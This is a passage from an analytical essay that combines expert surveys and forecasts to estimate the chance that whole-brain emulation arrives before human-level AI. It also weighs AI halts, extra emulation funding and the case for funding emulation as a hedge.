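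| A worm model trained on thousands of animals behaves correctly in new situations | Nobody has collected the data | Slightly earlier if it works, much later if it fails |
| A virtual fly walks using its own nerve cord circuits, without a ready-made controller | Wiring available | Slightly earlier |
| An emulated animal remembers what the original learned | Not yet possible | Much earlier, especially for a person emulation |
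| An emulated animal learns something new as the real one would | Not yet possible | Much earlier, especially for a working emulation |
| Researchers map a whole mouse brain by 2033 | About 0.2% mapped densely | Somewhat earlier if they do, somewhat later if they are still far off |
| Another virtual animal moves realistically with the help of a pre-trained body | Done in March 2026 | No change |

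## How likely emulation is to come first, calculated from the forecasts

Comparing the median dates for emulation and AI shows which is more likely to come first, but not how much more likely. Even with median dates of 2064 for emulation and 2040 for AI, emulation could come first if brain research went unusually well or AI research went unusually badly.

To estimate the chance of that, divide the future into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that emulation arrives during it by the chance that human-level AI is still missing at that time, then add up the results:

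P(emulation first) = Σ P(emulation arrives in period i) × P(no human-level AI yet in period i)

This sum treats the two forecasts as independent, so that learning the date of one would tell us nothing about the other.

### The forecasts of 2012 to 2014

Sandberg's 2014 simulation gives dates for emulation, assuming it ever becomes possible. Müller and Bostrom's survey gives dates for AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Its median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075, so the chance that AI would still be missing was 90%, 50% and 10% in those years. The table below interpolates linearly between these points and assumes a 5% chance that AI is still missing after 2080, which is a guess.

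| Period | Chance emulation arrives | Average chance AI is still missing | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2040 | 2.4% | 61% | 1.5% |
| 2040–2053 | 22.6% | 43% | 9.7% |
| 2053–2064 | 25% | 29% | 7.3% |
| 2064–2080 | 25% | 14% | 3.5% |
| After 2080 | 25% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Total | 100% | | About 23% |

Based on the forecasts of the time, emulation had a 20–25% chance of coming first. Doubling the guess about the years after 2080 would add only about one percentage point. Using the dates from the survey's top-cited AI authors (2024, 2050 and 2070) raises the total to about 27%.

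The 23% chance that emulation comes first excludes the 20% of Sandberg's runs in which computers never become good enough. Including those runs lowers it to about 19%. His alternative computing data give earlier dates for emulation, which raises the chance to 28%, but computers never become good enough in 51% of those runs. Including them lowers the chance to 14%.

Someone who trusted both sources in 2014 would have had good reason to take seriously the possibility that emulation would come first, even though AI was more likely to. The result doesn't support Hanson's view that emulation was more likely to come first, because his estimate for AI was centuries longer than the survey's.

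### What the 2026 panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters. In April and May 2026, it asked them how likely it was that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

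Those dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never reaches agreement this century. When that is included, the chance of AGI is only about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 50% by about 2057 and 60% by 2065.

That is later than the 2040 median from the earlier survey, even though AI improved enormously in between. A likely reason is that LEAP set a much higher standard. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. An AI could do most jobs as well as a typical person for years before meeting that definition. An early emulation costing 40 times as much as a senior professional would be too expensive to qualify.

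There are also reasons to think the panel is too cautious. It expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached three hours and six minutes. Todd's 2025 extrapolation of AI trends, which critics dismissed as hype, also predicted slower progress than occurred.

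### Shorter forecasts

*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, expects AI to reach human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities within two to three years.

The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines, gives a more detailed forecast. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Halstead, the most cautious about his own model's output, put the chance of an automated coder at 60%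 by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

An automated coder isn't human-level AI, so this "short forecast" assumes that human-level AI takes another five years. That gives a 60% chance that it has arrived by 2035 and an 80% chance by 2040. After that, the forecast assumes that the chance it still hasn't arrived halves every 20 years. This is considerably more cautious than Hassabis's forecast.

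### The calculation with current dates

The median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 50% chance by 2125. A straight line between those estimates gives 30% by 2100.

Schons gives dates without probabilities. For illustration, suppose the chance of human emulation is 10% by his optimistic date of about 2048, 50% by 2070 and 90% by 2098. The last two dates are roughly the start and end of his later range. These probabilities are generous, since all his dates for human emulation depend on success with a much smaller brain.

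The table counts only emulations that arrive before 2100, because LEAP's question stops there.

| Emulation forecast | Period | Chance emulation arrives | AI still missing (LEAP) | Product | AI still missing (short forecast) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schons | Before 2048 | 10% | 71% | 7.1% | 17% | 1.7% |
| | 2048–2070 | 40% | 48% | 19.2% | 11% | 4.4% |
| | 2070–2098 | 40% | 29% | 11.6% | 5% | 2.0% |
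| | Total | 90% | | About 38% | | About 8% |
| Neuroscientists | Before 2075 | 10% | 47% | 4.7% | 10% | 1.0% |
| | 2075–2100 | 20% | 27% | 5.4% | 4% | 0.8% |
| | Total | 30% | | About 10% | | About 2% |

The 38% comes from combining a generous reading of Schons with a very demanding definition of AGI. The first human emulation he forecasts may also be unable to hold a job. The short forecast uses a definition closer to the usual meaning of "human-level AI".

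Even the 8% is probably too high. It halves to 4% if researchers have only an even chance of emulating a fish or fly. It falls to about 5% if emulations need ten more years of development after the first demonstration to do useful work.

### What changes the answer most

The chance that emulation comes first falls roughly fivefold when the short AI forecast replaces LEAP's, and about fourfold when the neuroscientists' emulation forecast replaces Schons's. With Sandberg's old emulation dates, the chance also falls, from 23% to about 10%, when the short AI forecast replaces the 2012 survey.

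The exact year in which AI is expected matters little. Moving the short forecast's 80% date from 2040 to 2035 lowers Schons's result only from 8% to 7%, because emulation has so little chance of arriving that early. The chance that AI will still not have arrived in the second half of the century matters much more. If that chance stayed at 20% after 2040 instead of halving every 20 years, the result would be 18%.

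Two people who both expect human-level AI around 2032 can therefore reasonably disagree about how likely emulation is to come first. One may think that if AI hadn't reached human level by 2040, it would have hit a fundamental obstacle, while the other may think it would just need a few more years.

### When the forecasts depend on each other

The arrival dates of emulation and AI aren't really independent, but some connections between them don't affect which comes first. If superhuman AI arrives in 2035 and produces an emulation in 2038, AI still came first, so that future already counts against emulation in the calculation, however quickly emulation follows.

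The calculation should also use the chance of emulation in a world where human-level AI hasn't arrived. If some neuroscientists chose earlier dates because they expected superhuman AI to help, even the 10% and 2% in the table are too high.

AI tools can raise emulation's chance of coming first only if they speed it up before AI reaches human level. Software that traces neurons is the best example of such a tool. But Schons has already allowed for better tracing, so only help beyond what he expected would raise emulation's chances above those in the table.

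Most other connections between the two timelines lower the chance that emulation comes first. A war, a depression or a chip shortage would delay both technologies, so in many of the futures without AI in 2060, brain research would also have been held back. If there is a 10% chance that AI has not arrived by some date and a 40% chance that emulation has, and the two are independent, the chance of having emulation without AI is 4%. If emulation's chance is only 20% in the futures without AI, that figure falls to 2%. Discoveries about the brain could also help AI developers, which would remove some of the futures in which emulation would otherwise have come first.

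Funding could shift the estimate in either direction. Epoch AI points out that if AI arrives by another route, there is less economic reason to develop emulation, but this mostly affects what happens after AI has already come first. If the AI industry visibly failed, money, chips and engineers might move to brain research. That would make emulation more likely in the futures where it has time to come first. Assuming that the two arrival dates are independent probably still overstates emulation's chances, because causes that would delay both are easier to identify than a source of new funding.

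### A long halt to AI development

Forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033. If emulation arrived in 2048, Schons's optimistic date, it would come first only if something delayed AGI by 15 years. The delay would have to be 35 to 65 years for the later part of his range, and more than 90 years for the neuroscientists' median date.

Governments could in principle impose such a delay. The short forecast leaves this out because Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible. A halt would have to survive changes of government and the temptation to cheat. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 46% chance of lasting 15 years and a 17% chance of lasting 35.

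Some people want to slow AI, but nobody has yet imposed anything close to this. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative proposals for regulating the pace of frontier AI in the United States, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. American rules wouldn't bind developers elsewhere, and a slowdown might delay AI by only a few years.

The halt would also have to spare emulation. Governments would probably enforce it by restricting large collections of AI chips, and a single human emulation might need 20,000 chips. A halt that allowed brain research to continue until 2070 would make emulation much more likely to come first, but even a 5% chance of such a halt would add only two or three percentage points to the 8% in the table.

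### AI-scale money for emulation

Sponsors could try to speed up emulation instead of delaying AI. They would have to cut 15 years from Schons's optimistic schedule for emulation to beat AI that arrives in 2033.

More money could speed up brain mapping. The State of Brain Emulation Report projects that the cost of a connectome will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, and uses a budget of $100 billion for a human connectome. That is roughly a quarter of what Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested in 2025.

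Laboratory work is much harder to speed up with money. On Schons's schedule, even a fully funded project that started at the beginning of 2027 would finish its first step, a fish or fly, between 2030 and 2035, with mouse and human brains still to come. Collecting the combined wiring and activity data for a single young zebrafish has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and taken hundreds of trial-and-error attempts. A better-funded project could make many attempts at once, and later data sets should be cheaper, but researchers need the results from small brains before they know what to measure in large ones.

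If enormous funding brought all of Schons's dates forward by ten years, emulation's chance of coming first on the short forecast would rise from 8% to about 14%. About a third of that would come from a 10% chance of human emulation before 2038, which seems far too high. There is also still no sign of anyone offering the money.

### A lasting stall in AI

For emulation to come first, a technical stall would have to delay AI by as much as a halt would, but nobody would have to enforce the stall.

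The best evidence that AI might take this long is the LEAP forecast, which gives a 60% chance of no AGI by 2050. Forecasts of AI also have a poor track record. Müller and Bostrom noted that they tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever people make them. But many forecasters now expect AI within five years, extrapolating from systems that already do some professional work.

Recent AI progress shows little sign of a stall. The AI Futures Project compared events with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers thought absurdly fast, and found that AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. The group was assessing its own predictions, and the comparison covers less than two years. It can't rule out an obstacle that appears only near human level, but for emulation to come first, AI progress would have to slow abruptly and stay slow for at least 15 years.

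A stall in AI might also slow brain research. If AI stalled because chips stopped improving, the computers needed for a detailed emulation would stay expensive too. Emulation would have the best chance of coming first if AI stalled for lack of an idea that neuroscientists couldn't supply.

### Emulation as a hedge

Some supporters want to fund emulation as insurance, even though they expect AI to come first. If AI stalled or governments halted it, the world would already be working on another route to human-level minds. A funder should also care more about how much an extra dollar would change than about which technology is likelier to come first. Since so few people work on emulation, a small grant could make a noticeable difference.

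The usual reply is that the money would come too late, a possibility Sandberg himself raised in his keynote "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?", listed in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023). If AI arrives in the early 2030s, emulation won't be ready however much people spend now, and superhuman AI would soon redo most of the research better. If AI is delayed for decades, funders will have plenty of time to notice and pay for emulation.

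The second half of that reply is weaker than the first, because some of the work has to happen in sequence. A project that starts in 2040 can't catch up with an earlier one just by spending more. If early funding brought all of Schons's dates forward by five years, emulation's chance of coming first on the short forecast would rise from 8% to about 10%. Whether that gain is worth the money depends on how much better the world would be if emulation came first, and people disagree about that too. Some fear that brain research would mainly help AI developers.

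The hedge makes more sense if it is funded in small stages than if it is treated as a race against AI. Emulating a fish or a fly would cost about $100 million, by Schons's estimate, and would test the most uncertain part of the science. Funders could then see whether it worked, and whether AI had arrived, before spending billions on emulating a mouse or a human.
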